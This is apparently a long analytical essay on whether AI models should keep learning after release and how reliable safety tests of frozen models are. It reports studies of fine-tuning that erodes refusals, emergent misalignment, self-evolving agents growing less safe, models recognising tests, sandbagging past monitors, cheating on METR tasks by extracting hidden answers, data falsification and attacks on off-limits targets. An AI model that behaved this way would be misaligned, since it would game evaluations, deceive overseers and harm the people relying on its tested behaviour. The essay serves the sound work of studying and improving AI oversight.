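A network with only two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. In network A both weights are 1, and in network B they are 10 and 0.1. Both networks multiply any input by 1, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Now train each on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the right output is 2. Both networks output 1, which is too low by 1. Ordinary training raises each weight by the learning rate times the error times the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new outputs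 are

Network A: (1 + 0.1 × 1) × (1 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.21

Network B: (10 + 0.1 × 0.1) × (0.1 + 0.1 × 10) = 11.011

Network A has moved a little towards 2, while B has gone far past it. Bakman and colleagues show that large networks have enough spare weights for a much worse outcome. For any harmless update, a large network can have weights that let it pass every test before the update but make it give a forbidden answer afterwards.

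They also built such models deliberately. Their fragile version of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with 3 billion weights, responded safely to 95.4 percent of one set of harmful requests. After a single training step on 32 harmless examples, that rate fell to 8.5 percent. The ordinary version's rate barely changed, from 97.5 to 97.3 percent. When the harmless examples were maths problems, the fragile version's rate fell only to 92.3 percent.

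Bakman and colleagues report reassuring results for ordinary models, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such fragile models. But testers who see only a model's answers can't tell whether it is this fragile. To learn how it behaves after an update, they have to test the updated model or examine its weights.

### The last-mover advantage

Developers train a model to behave safely only after pretraining, in which it learns from a huge body of text. They then freeze the weights, so nothing later can overwrite the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. A model that keeps learning in use loses this advantage, because what it learns on the job changes its weights after safety training has ended.

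Methods that prevent catastrophic forgetting wouldn't necessarily keep a model safe as it learns. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that researchers designed these methods to preserve performance on earlier tasks, and that preserving safe behaviour is a different problem. A model could keep every skill it had learned and still refuse fewer harmful requests. A developer that checked only for lost skills would conclude that the method had worked.

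A developer also cannot repeat the full safety training after every update. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining as too large and expensive to do repeatedly. A short round of safety training would cost much less, but it would have to undo whatever changes the latest experience had made to the model.

Developers can also make models safer by removing dangerous text, such as details of biological weapons, before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that this was the strongest available defence against people who retrain a model to do harm. A frozen model can still read the missing material during a session, but only a limited amount at a time.

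A learning agent could accumulate the same material over months. Suppose a developer removes a thousand risky papers from a model's training data, and a laboratory's agent reads five of them each working day for legitimate research. After 200 working days, it has read them all and may have absorbed much of what the developer left out. The agent could also absorb descriptions of the monitors meant to catch it misbehaving. Someone could exploit this learning on purpose, to restore dangerous knowledge or weaken a model's refusals.

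Filtering would still influence the model's early tendencies, and developers of open-weight models already face this weakness. A developer could also screen the material the agent learns from during use, which is easier if the agent stores its lessons as text.

### A year of daily updates

Suppose an agent updates its weights once a day, and each update has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an unwanted change, such as a weaker refusal. The figure is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. If the updates are independent and such changes last, the chance of at least one in a year is

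1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup> ≈ 0.31

or about 31 percent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that a test result for a learning model has a half-life, and these numbers give it a length. After 693 days, the chance that the agent has had no unwanted change falls to one half. If the daily risk were 1 percent, that would take only 69 days.

If 10,000 customers each had an agent that learned separately and updated daily, the developer would have 3.65 million versions to test each year. An automatic test that took an hour on one chip would keep about 417 chips busy all year, which a large developer could afford. But some dangers need expert testers, and if each version took an expert a day, the developer would need 10,000 experts working every day. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that nobody can test every step of a general system that adapts often and separately for each user.

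Even automatic test results would be hard to act on. The updates would cause about 3,650 unwanted changes a year. A test that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless updates would raise about 36,500 false alarms, so only one alarm in eleven would be real.

Chan notes that the difficulty of testing depends on how many models are learning, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute, which comes to 263 million versions a year. She also warns that models could adapt to tests that developers run repeatedly. Testers can avoid some of this by testing a copy with learning switched off, as long as nobody feeds the results back into training.

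The results differ if unwanted changes aren't independent, as they might all come from one shared model or cluster in a few risky jobs. The average risk per update is 0.1 percent throughout the table.

| Arrangement | Updates to test in a year | Customers affected by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate agents with equal risk | 3.65 million | About 3,060 |
| One shared model for 10,000 customers | 365 | Nobody in 69 percent of cases, all 10,000 in 31 percent |
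| 10,000 separate agents, with all the risk in 1,000 of them | 365,000 if testers know which 1,000, otherwise 3.65 million | About 970 |

Sharing one model makes thorough testing practical, since 365 tests cover every customer, but a single missed fault also reaches all of them. When failures cluster in risky jobs, fewer customers are affected, but almost every agent in those jobs goes wrong. Clustering also makes averages misleading. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found in its experiments that losses of ability tended to concentrate in a few of the paths that learning agents took, so average performance could improve while some agents became much worse.

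Earlier changes could also affect later ones. An agent that has refused less for a month may receive more of the requests it used to refuse, and learn from those too. The risk would then rise through the year, though it would fall if later experience tended to correct earlier mistakes.

### Rewards met on the job

Before release, a developer can choose what a model trains on and remove tasks that encourage bad habits, but it has much less control over what the model learns from once it is working. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to the way jobs change people: someone paid by the hour may become less honest about their time, and someone in sales may become better at manipulating people. An agent that learns from whatever succeeds could change in the same way, without anyone telling it to deceive. Cursor's Composer showed a mild form of this when it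 learned to make invalid requests and ask needless questions because its reward didn't penalise them.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updated an agent's weights while simulated users interacted with it. After each user reply, a second model judged whether the agent's last answer had satisfied the user. If the reply contained a correction, the second model also turned it into a hint about what the agent should have done. The system then trained the agent on both the judgments and the hints.

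A larger language model played three users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted the agent to do maths homework that didn't look AI-written, and asked for a revision whenever an answer contained signs such as bold type or numbered lists, but never mentioned this preference in the first message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions it took until the agent's first answer suited the student three times in a row. It took an average of 19.2 sessions when the student had a separate model and 11.6 when all three users shared one. A system that kept notes instead of changing weights needed between 13 and 14 in both cases.

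*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites this as a possible case of an agent learning from a bad incentive, because the student was hiding their use of AI. But plain formatting is harmless, and the experiment measured how quickly the agent adapted, not whether it became less honest. The experiment still shows that an agent can learn a user's wishes from about a dozen conversations without its developer considering whether it should. In the shared version, the same weights also learned from the teaching assistant who was grading the homework.

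*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes another method, which trains a model on users' replies in real conversations. The paper reports better instruction-following, but warns that training on these replies may reward evasive or misleading answers.

The best-known case of user feedback making a leading model worse involved an ordinary release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. That May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had thought the model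 seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery.

OpenAI trained this version, tested it and released it with fixed weights, so this wasn't continual learning. The mistake was easier to notice and fix because users could compare the new version with the old one, and OpenAI could bring the old one back. If ratings had changed the weights a little every night, the flattery might have grown too slowly for anyone to notice, and OpenAI would have had to work out which night's version to restore.

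### Reflection on conflicting goals

An agent's goals might also change because it thinks about them. Suppose a company tells its customer service agent to be honest and to keep customers calm. When a delivery is badly late, the agent has to choose between the two. It reasons that keeping customers calm is the real purpose of the job, and that honesty matters only when it helps. A frozen model that keeps no notes loses that conclusion when the session ends, but a learning agent might keep it and apply it to the next thousand customers.

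*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the broader process value systematization, a term from the researcher Richard Ngo. An agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, wider value. Some people reach utilitarianism this way, starting from ordinary moral intuitions and ending up caring mainly about total welfare. This can lead to conclusions most people welcome, such as more concern for animals, or ones nearly everyone would find appalling.

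Conflicting instructions are only one possible trigger. An agent might face a situation where nobody has settled what people want, or it might revise its view of a basic idea such as consciousness and then change its mind about whose welfare counts. Developers may even encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values the company wants the model to have and expresses the hope that Claude will endorse them after careful thought.

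One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post responds that large goals contain smaller ones, and a capable agent must often ask whether these are worth pursuing. It concedes that the agent may not question its highest goals in this way, and that several researchers disagree about what would trigger this kind of change. The route is plausible, but the case for it rests on analogies with people, so it deserves less weight than the effects of rewards, which researchers have observed.

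### Spread between instances

Today the main way one copy of a model can influence another is through people. The post cites Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuaded users to share text online that would bring out the same persona in other people's chats. Copies that shared a memory or a set of weights wouldn't need people to pass anything on.

Useful lessons would spread this way, but the researcher Alex Mallen argues that some harmful values have an advantage. An agent that comes to want influence over the future has a reason, which other agents lack, to shape what later copies learn. Over many rounds of sharing, the desire for influence could become more common even if it started out rare. The argument depends on agents being able to affect what the shared model learns, so it applies less when the developer selects the lessons itself.

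Notes in plain language are usually the safer way for an agent to learn, but an agent that stores everything it has learned in text files could copy itself to another system by copying those files, without stealing any weights.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) tested two of these routes on open and closed models. In one, a single agent repeatedly earned high rewards by breaking rules. In the other, agents could imitate one another's rule-breaking. Models that initially followed the rules moved rapidly towards breaking them, and existing training methods gave only limited protection. The results are evidence of what happens when rule-breaking is rewarded, but the tests didn't measure how often ordinary jobs would reward it.

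### One-off fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on weight changes comes from one-off fine-tuning, in which researchers choose some training material, change the weights once and test the result. Continual learning could have larger effects, because a deployed agent would take in far more material and nobody would select it. The effects could also be smaller, because the material would be more varied than a narrow set of examples.

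In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure computer code. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered as well as its content.

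Other narrow material can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models that researchers had made misaligned by training each on medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered each of 168 questions outside its subject eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the finance model 34.5 percent and the sports model 27.3 percent.

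*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, found a weaker effect after fine-tuning models on examples with nothing malicious in them. One set expressed aesthetic preferences, and another expressed scatological ones. The fine-tuned models answered eight open questions 150 times each, and GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. Answers that scored above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. That was true of 5.88 percent of them after the aesthetic training and 4.52 percent after the scatological training. The paper compares these rates with 4.01 percent in an earlier experiment that used deliberately misaligned code.

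These rates are rough because they come from only eight questions, with another model as the judge, and they aren't comparable with the much higher ones for medicine, finance and sport. But they make it less likely that a developer could make learning safe just by blocking harmful material. An agent's everyday work might contain nothing that a filter would catch and still change how it behaves elsewhere. The change needn't be sinister. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality.

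*SafeAnchor* (2026) gathers research on why safety training is so easily undone. One finding is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a small change that stops the model from opening with a refusal can alter the rest of the answer. Another is that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when developers fine-tune them further, and that larger models do so more. *SafeAnchor* argues that a series of updates must make the problem worse, and that existing defences deal only with a single round of training. The claim that repeated updates make the problem worse is reasonable but not certain, since a later round could also repair earlier damage. Testing it requires experiments that train a model over several rounds.

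### Agents that keep learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed themselves in several ways. The tests closest to weight updates in deployment used models that trained on tasks they made themselves. In one system, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and updates its weights from the results. Shao and colleagues trained two versions with 7 billion weights for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell gradually, although the training data contained no harmful material.

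Those two models are weak evidence about losing safety training, because they started from versions that hadn't had full safety training. Two other systems are better evidence. One started from a 70-billion-weight model that had already been trained for safety, and it also became less safe. The other, a computer-use agent called SEAgent, practised on tasks based on its recent failures. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this practice, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

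Changes outside the weights also had large effects. An agent built on a programming model with 480 billion weights wrote notes on its strategies over three rounds of ordinary software work. When it could read those notes, it refused 54.4 percent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 percent. In another test, a customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60, it had become much less safe.

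Slow decline and sudden change call for different testing. Regular tests are likely to catch a slow decline before it goes far, but a sudden change can cause harm between tests, and the conversation that triggered the change may look entirely ordinary.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and let agents build up a store of lessons from harmless tasks only. They then gave the agents harmful tasks in a web browser. To check whether the content of the lessons affected the results, and not just the added text, they ran a control test that replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that succeeded.

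| Model | Before | With lessons from harmless tasks | With extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer text made little difference, so the lessons themselves must account for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues argue that lessons from successful work describe how to get something done but not when to stop, which makes the agent more willing to act. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at a time. Their safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. When the agents also stored examples of refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but began to refuse harmless ones too.

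These agents used older models than companies sell now, and newer ones may lose less of their safety. The overall pattern is still more convincing than any single figure, because safety got worse in all seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested and in several different kinds of system that Shao and colleagues studied. None of these experiments tracked a frontier model whose weights changed through months of real use, which is the case that matters most here.

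Shao and colleagues also tried some fixes. Brief safety training after self-training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-training. Telling the programming agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9 percent, far below the original 99.4 percent.

A repair that seems to work may not last once the agent starts learning again. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on 683 papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little research that checks whether repairs last. They point out that although one successful attack shows that an agent is vulnerable, blocking one bad action doesn't show that its cause is gone. The agent may already have used the lesson behind it to write other notes, build a tool or update its weights. The developer can always go back to the tested checkpoint,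 but the customer then loses everything the agent has learned since.

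## How reliable tests of frozen models are now

Going back to a tested checkpoint protects customers only if the tests were reliable. Test results can mislead even when the weights are fixed, because the model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, may be too capable for the test to measure, or may later work from notes the testers never saw.

### Models that recognise tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an experimental training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released this September, gives higher figures from a different set of Apollo's tests. Astra's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 41.1 percent of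 samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at the highest setting.

Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence that the model was well-behaved, because it recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

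A simple calculation shows how recognition weakens a good result. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be well-behaved or to misbehave whenever it believes nobody is checking. A well-behaved model passes the test 95 percent of the time. If the other kind seldom notices tests and passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is well-behaved from 50 to 83 percent:

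0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

If the other kind usually notices and passes 90 percent of the time, the same pass raises the chance only to 51 percent.

Models recognize tests less often when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra write that turn again. Astra's reasoning showed that it recognized the test in 9.6 percent of these cases, far below the rates in Apollo's tests but above Sol's 2.8 percent and the 0.76 percent in the original records. One likely giveaway is that another model has to imitate the tools Astra uses. When OpenAI had a judge model pick the real record from each pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart.

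In this simulation, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, 53 percent fewer than the 73 it flagged for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra had about 57 percent fewer. Astra's better result therefore isn't explained by cases where the models said they recognised a test. This is some of the best evidence that a test of a frozen model can still be informative.

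### Recognition that models don't state

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could still often distinguish them from real use.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open-weight models for signs that they recognize when they are being tested. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read 16 pairs of sentences, one saying the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity as a simple detector. Given a real user's message and a test question, the detector could tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time at its best layer in each model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers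 showed no sign that the model recognized a test, and the detector's scores hardly predicted which answers would.

The detector may have responded partly to differences in style between chats and test questions, and these models are much smaller than the leading ones. But the result suggests that testers can't rely on a model's output to show when it has recognized a test.

Anthropic now checks whether its models recognize a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for this unstated recognition in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means that internal signs of recognition were connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how recognition changed those choices,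 so readers can't tell whether real users get a better or worse model than the audit suggests.

Detecting a test doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and in similar real programming work. In the test, a model meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access, and should not try to get round it. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

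This seems to have happened because some models misjudged what the test was measuring. Models that realised it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The second group presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

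A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found the opposite effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

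Other researchers find little effect of either kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Recognizing a test therefore adds an error to the results, and testers can't know its size or direction without measuring it for each model and each test.

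The problem is likely to grow. According to Infobae, OpenAI says each generation of its models is better at spotting tests, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to American companies.

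### Abilities beyond the range of the test

Models can also cheat on tests of what they can do. When METR tried in June to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden tests would check.

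Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if cheating counts as success, and 50 percent if the tester discards the four tasks. If the model's limit is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, the tester could conclude that the limit is shorter than these tasks, longer, or exactly this length. METR (2026) had the same difficulty with real data.

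| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure reliably |

The middle range extends beyond five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

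METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores supplied by OpenAI. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's reliance on this evidence shows how little it could settle with its own test. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. It says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

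Longer tasks and tighter security could fix this test, but they wouldn't help against a model that deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Nobody has shown that Astra sandbags without being told to, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence that a model lacks them if it could have scored low on purpose.

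### When good results are hard to interpret

Sol's cheating partly reassured METR because it was obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. By the same reasoning, a better-behaved successor is harder to judge, because it might have improved or might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says that tests before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

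Astra, the next flagship, behaved better in OpenAI's tests. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol made a serious attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on planted targets of this kind, so the result is some evidence of a general improvement.

Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, said the drop in particular misbehaviours to about zero suggested that OpenAI was playing "whack-a-mole", fixing individual problems and leaving their cause in place. A new test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives him some support. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that weren't part of the exercise. When the instructions ruled out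 internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

Even this finding is hard to interpret, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. Astra might attack only targets it believes are fake. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly decided that real systems were simulated and then attacked them.

### Months of stored notes

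Stored notes can change what a frozen model does, as the refund and web-browsing experiments showed, but before release, testers have no real notes to test with. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Alex Mallen's argument that invented notes are a poor substitute. Testers can write as many as they like, but it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work.

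Suppose an accounting agent notes in March that a supplier's invoices are always correct. In April it reads the note, skips a check and records that this saved an hour. In May it skips the check for similar suppliers, and a manager thanks it. By June it has a general rule that nobody wrote, based on real events and on people's reactions to its earlier choices. To reproduce this, a tester would have to invent four months of plausible, consistent invoices, replies and mistakes. A model that is good at spotting inconsistencies might still recognise the invented history as a test.

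Computing costs are a smaller obstacle, at least for text. In an automatic audit of 1,000 situations, each 5,000 tokens long, a model with an empty memory reads 5 million tokens. If it also has to read 125,000 tokens of notes in each situation (1,000 for each working day over about six months), the total is 130 million. Repeating the audit with 100 different sets of notes brings it to 13 billion, which would cost $26,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. A large developer could easily afford that, but the 100 sets would represent very few of the millions of histories that real users create.

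Developers could instead test copies of working agents at regular intervals, with their real notes. They wouldn't have to invent a history, but customers would have to let testers see private records, and the tests would come after release. Or developers could test agents with an empty memory and hope that the results still hold once the agents have notes. The post expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough if the notes are text and can't change an agent's behaviour too much from what was tested. If the notes are readable, a monitor can also check what an agent has concluded, as well as what it is doing.

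### What fixed weights still allow

Fixed weights keep their practical advantages despite these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that a fully frozen system's answers depend only on its input. Investigators can therefore rerun an incident if they have the conversation, the tools' replies and, if the product stores notes, the notes from that day.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database. Investigators load the same weights, notes and conversation, run the final step 1,000 times with simulated tools, and find that the agent deletes the database in 30 runs. They remove one ambiguous sentence from its instructions and repeat the test, and the agent deletes the database only once. They now have a probable cause and a remedy. A single rerun would almost certainly have missed the fault, and even 100 would have had about a 5 percent chance of missing it. OpenAI uses much the same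 technique when it simulates past programming tasks to compare a new model with an old one before release.

Investigators can rerun an incident on a frozen model even if the original tests missed the danger. If the model kept learning after release, they could do this only if the developer had saved its weights from that day.

Fixed weights also let testers correct their mistakes. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after publishing Astra's safety report, OpenAI revised the model's health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. It also added Astra's results on updated versions of its alignment tests. As long as the weights stay the same, such corrections apply to the model people have been using since its release. However, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Testers therefore need the saved weights, because a product's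 name doesn't identify a checkpoint.

Researchers can also use old checkpoints to answer new questions. Heidari and colleagues applied their detector to saved copies of Olmo3, an open-weight model, from four stages of its training. After pretraining, before it was trained as an assistant, the model could already distinguish tests from ordinary conversation to some extent. The distinction became clearer after the next stage and then stayed about the same. Researchers couldn't have traced this change if the developer had kept only the finished model.

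A developer can also restore an earlier version exactly, as OpenAI did when its GPT-4o update turned out to flatter users. Stored memory now makes a rollback less complete. If a faulty version has written notes for its users for a month, the restored version will read those notes, so the developer may also have to find and remove them.

### The case that fixed models decay

Keeping weights fixed also has risks. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning should usually keep learning after release if it still receives a reliable measure of how well it is doing. The world is too complex for any training period to cover, and it keeps changing as equipment wears out, customers want different things, unfamiliar situations arise, and the system's own actions alter what it meets next. A fixed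 system therefore gets worse after release, and again after each retraining.

The paper illustrates this with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A controller that stops learning eventually fails, while one that keeps learning adjusts to the extra friction. The paper's best commercial example is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with passengers using a system that learned from live results. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. Lyft estimated that the system increased its revenue by more than $30 million a year.

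Behdin and colleagues respond to opponents' safety argument that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively and list the ways it fails. They say such a system will either degrade, perhaps dangerously, or need people to intervene, which also carries risks. This is a fair objection to treating frozen models as safe by default. A frozen medical chatbot, for example, can become dangerous by continuing to recommend a drug after it has been withdrawn.

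How much this matters depends on how long a model stays in use. If a fixed model loses d points of performance a month and its developer replaces it every T months, its average loss is

d × T / 2

If a frozen model loses 1 point a month, one that is replaced every four months is on average 2 points below its starting level. If a business keeps one version for 16 months, as OpenAI allowed with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the average is 8 points below. Continual learning would be safer only if it did less damage than that, and nobody has measured the loss from freezing or the damage from continual learning for a leading language model.

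Unlike the pendulum, a language model can also keep up by reading today's news or a new drug warning, without any change to its weights. The paper accepts that this can count as continual learning, but leaves open whether a limited context is enough. It also accepts periodic retraining as a form of adaptation, and objects mainly that people, rather than the system, decide when it happens. That human decision is useful for safety because it gives people a chance to test the new version and refuse to release it.

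The argument also depends on a trustworthy reward. Lyft can count completed rides, but the only reward available to a general chatbot is often its users' approval, which can encourage flattery. The paper advises developers to keep a fallback ready in case a learning system behaves unexpectedly, and a frozen, tested checkpoint is an obvious candidate.

The decay argument is strongest where people are looking for weaknesses. Attackers keep learning after a model is frozen, and a trick that defeats it will keep working until the developer releases a new version or adds a filter outside the weights. In OpenAI's tests with attacks designed to beat its earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Sol refused fewer harmful requests than Astra did. A model that learned from use might adapt to such attacks sooner, but it would also be learning partly from the attackers.

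### Which of the two is temporary

Developers may stop freezing models, and tests of frozen models may stop being reliable, but either could happen without the other. Developers could keep weights fixed for another decade while their models became so good at recognising tests that a clean result meant very little. METR's trouble with Sol and Apollo's doubts about Astra both involved models with fixed weights, so a ban on weight updates wouldn't have prevented either.

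Tests can also become more reliable again. METR can write longer tasks, OpenAI can make its simulations more convincing, and researchers can get better at reading a model's internal activity. This work is easier while weights stay fixed, because researchers can try an improved test on a model whose faults they already know from months of public use. If developers start updating released models before that work is done, testers will have to find out whether a surprising result comes from the new test or from a change in the model.

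## Whether rules and agreements could keep models frozen

No major AI law requires a developer to freeze a model after release. Rules could still make freezing the easier choice if they required the developer to repeat its safety assessment after every change to the weights. But lawmakers and companies wrote most of today's rules for models released as separate versions, and a model that changes a little every night may never trigger a new assessment.

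Suppose a policy requires a developer to reassess a model whenever an update raises its score on a test of hacking skill by 5 percentage points, and the model gains 0.2 points a night. If the developer compares each version with the previous night's, it never has to reassess, even after a year, when the score has risen by 73 points. If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, it has to reassess on the 25th night. The second interpretation of the policy is better, but it works only if somebody keeps running the test.

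### Company policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Nine of them covered when or how often the company would test its models. The table below shows what starts a new assessment at three leading developers. It includes both Version 2.2 (2025) and Version 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

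| Policy | What starts a new assessment | Effect of small nightly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | A large gain in ability, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | A new assessment within six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The calendar, with a risk report every three to six months and some updates in between | The next report covers them |
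| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, or a change that leaves existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable" | Turning learning on would probably count, but later updates might not |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | A first release, or a later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | A new assessment only if someone notices the gain |

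Assessments on a fixed schedule suit gradual learning best, because they fall due whether or not anyone has noticed a change. But a model that updates every night would go through about 180 versions between reports six months apart. Anthropic also suggests, in its recommendations for the whole industry, that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers needn't write a new one for each release. For a learning model, that would be reasonable if the analysis limited how far the weights could drift. Without such limits, the developer would be assuming that later versions resemble the tested one.

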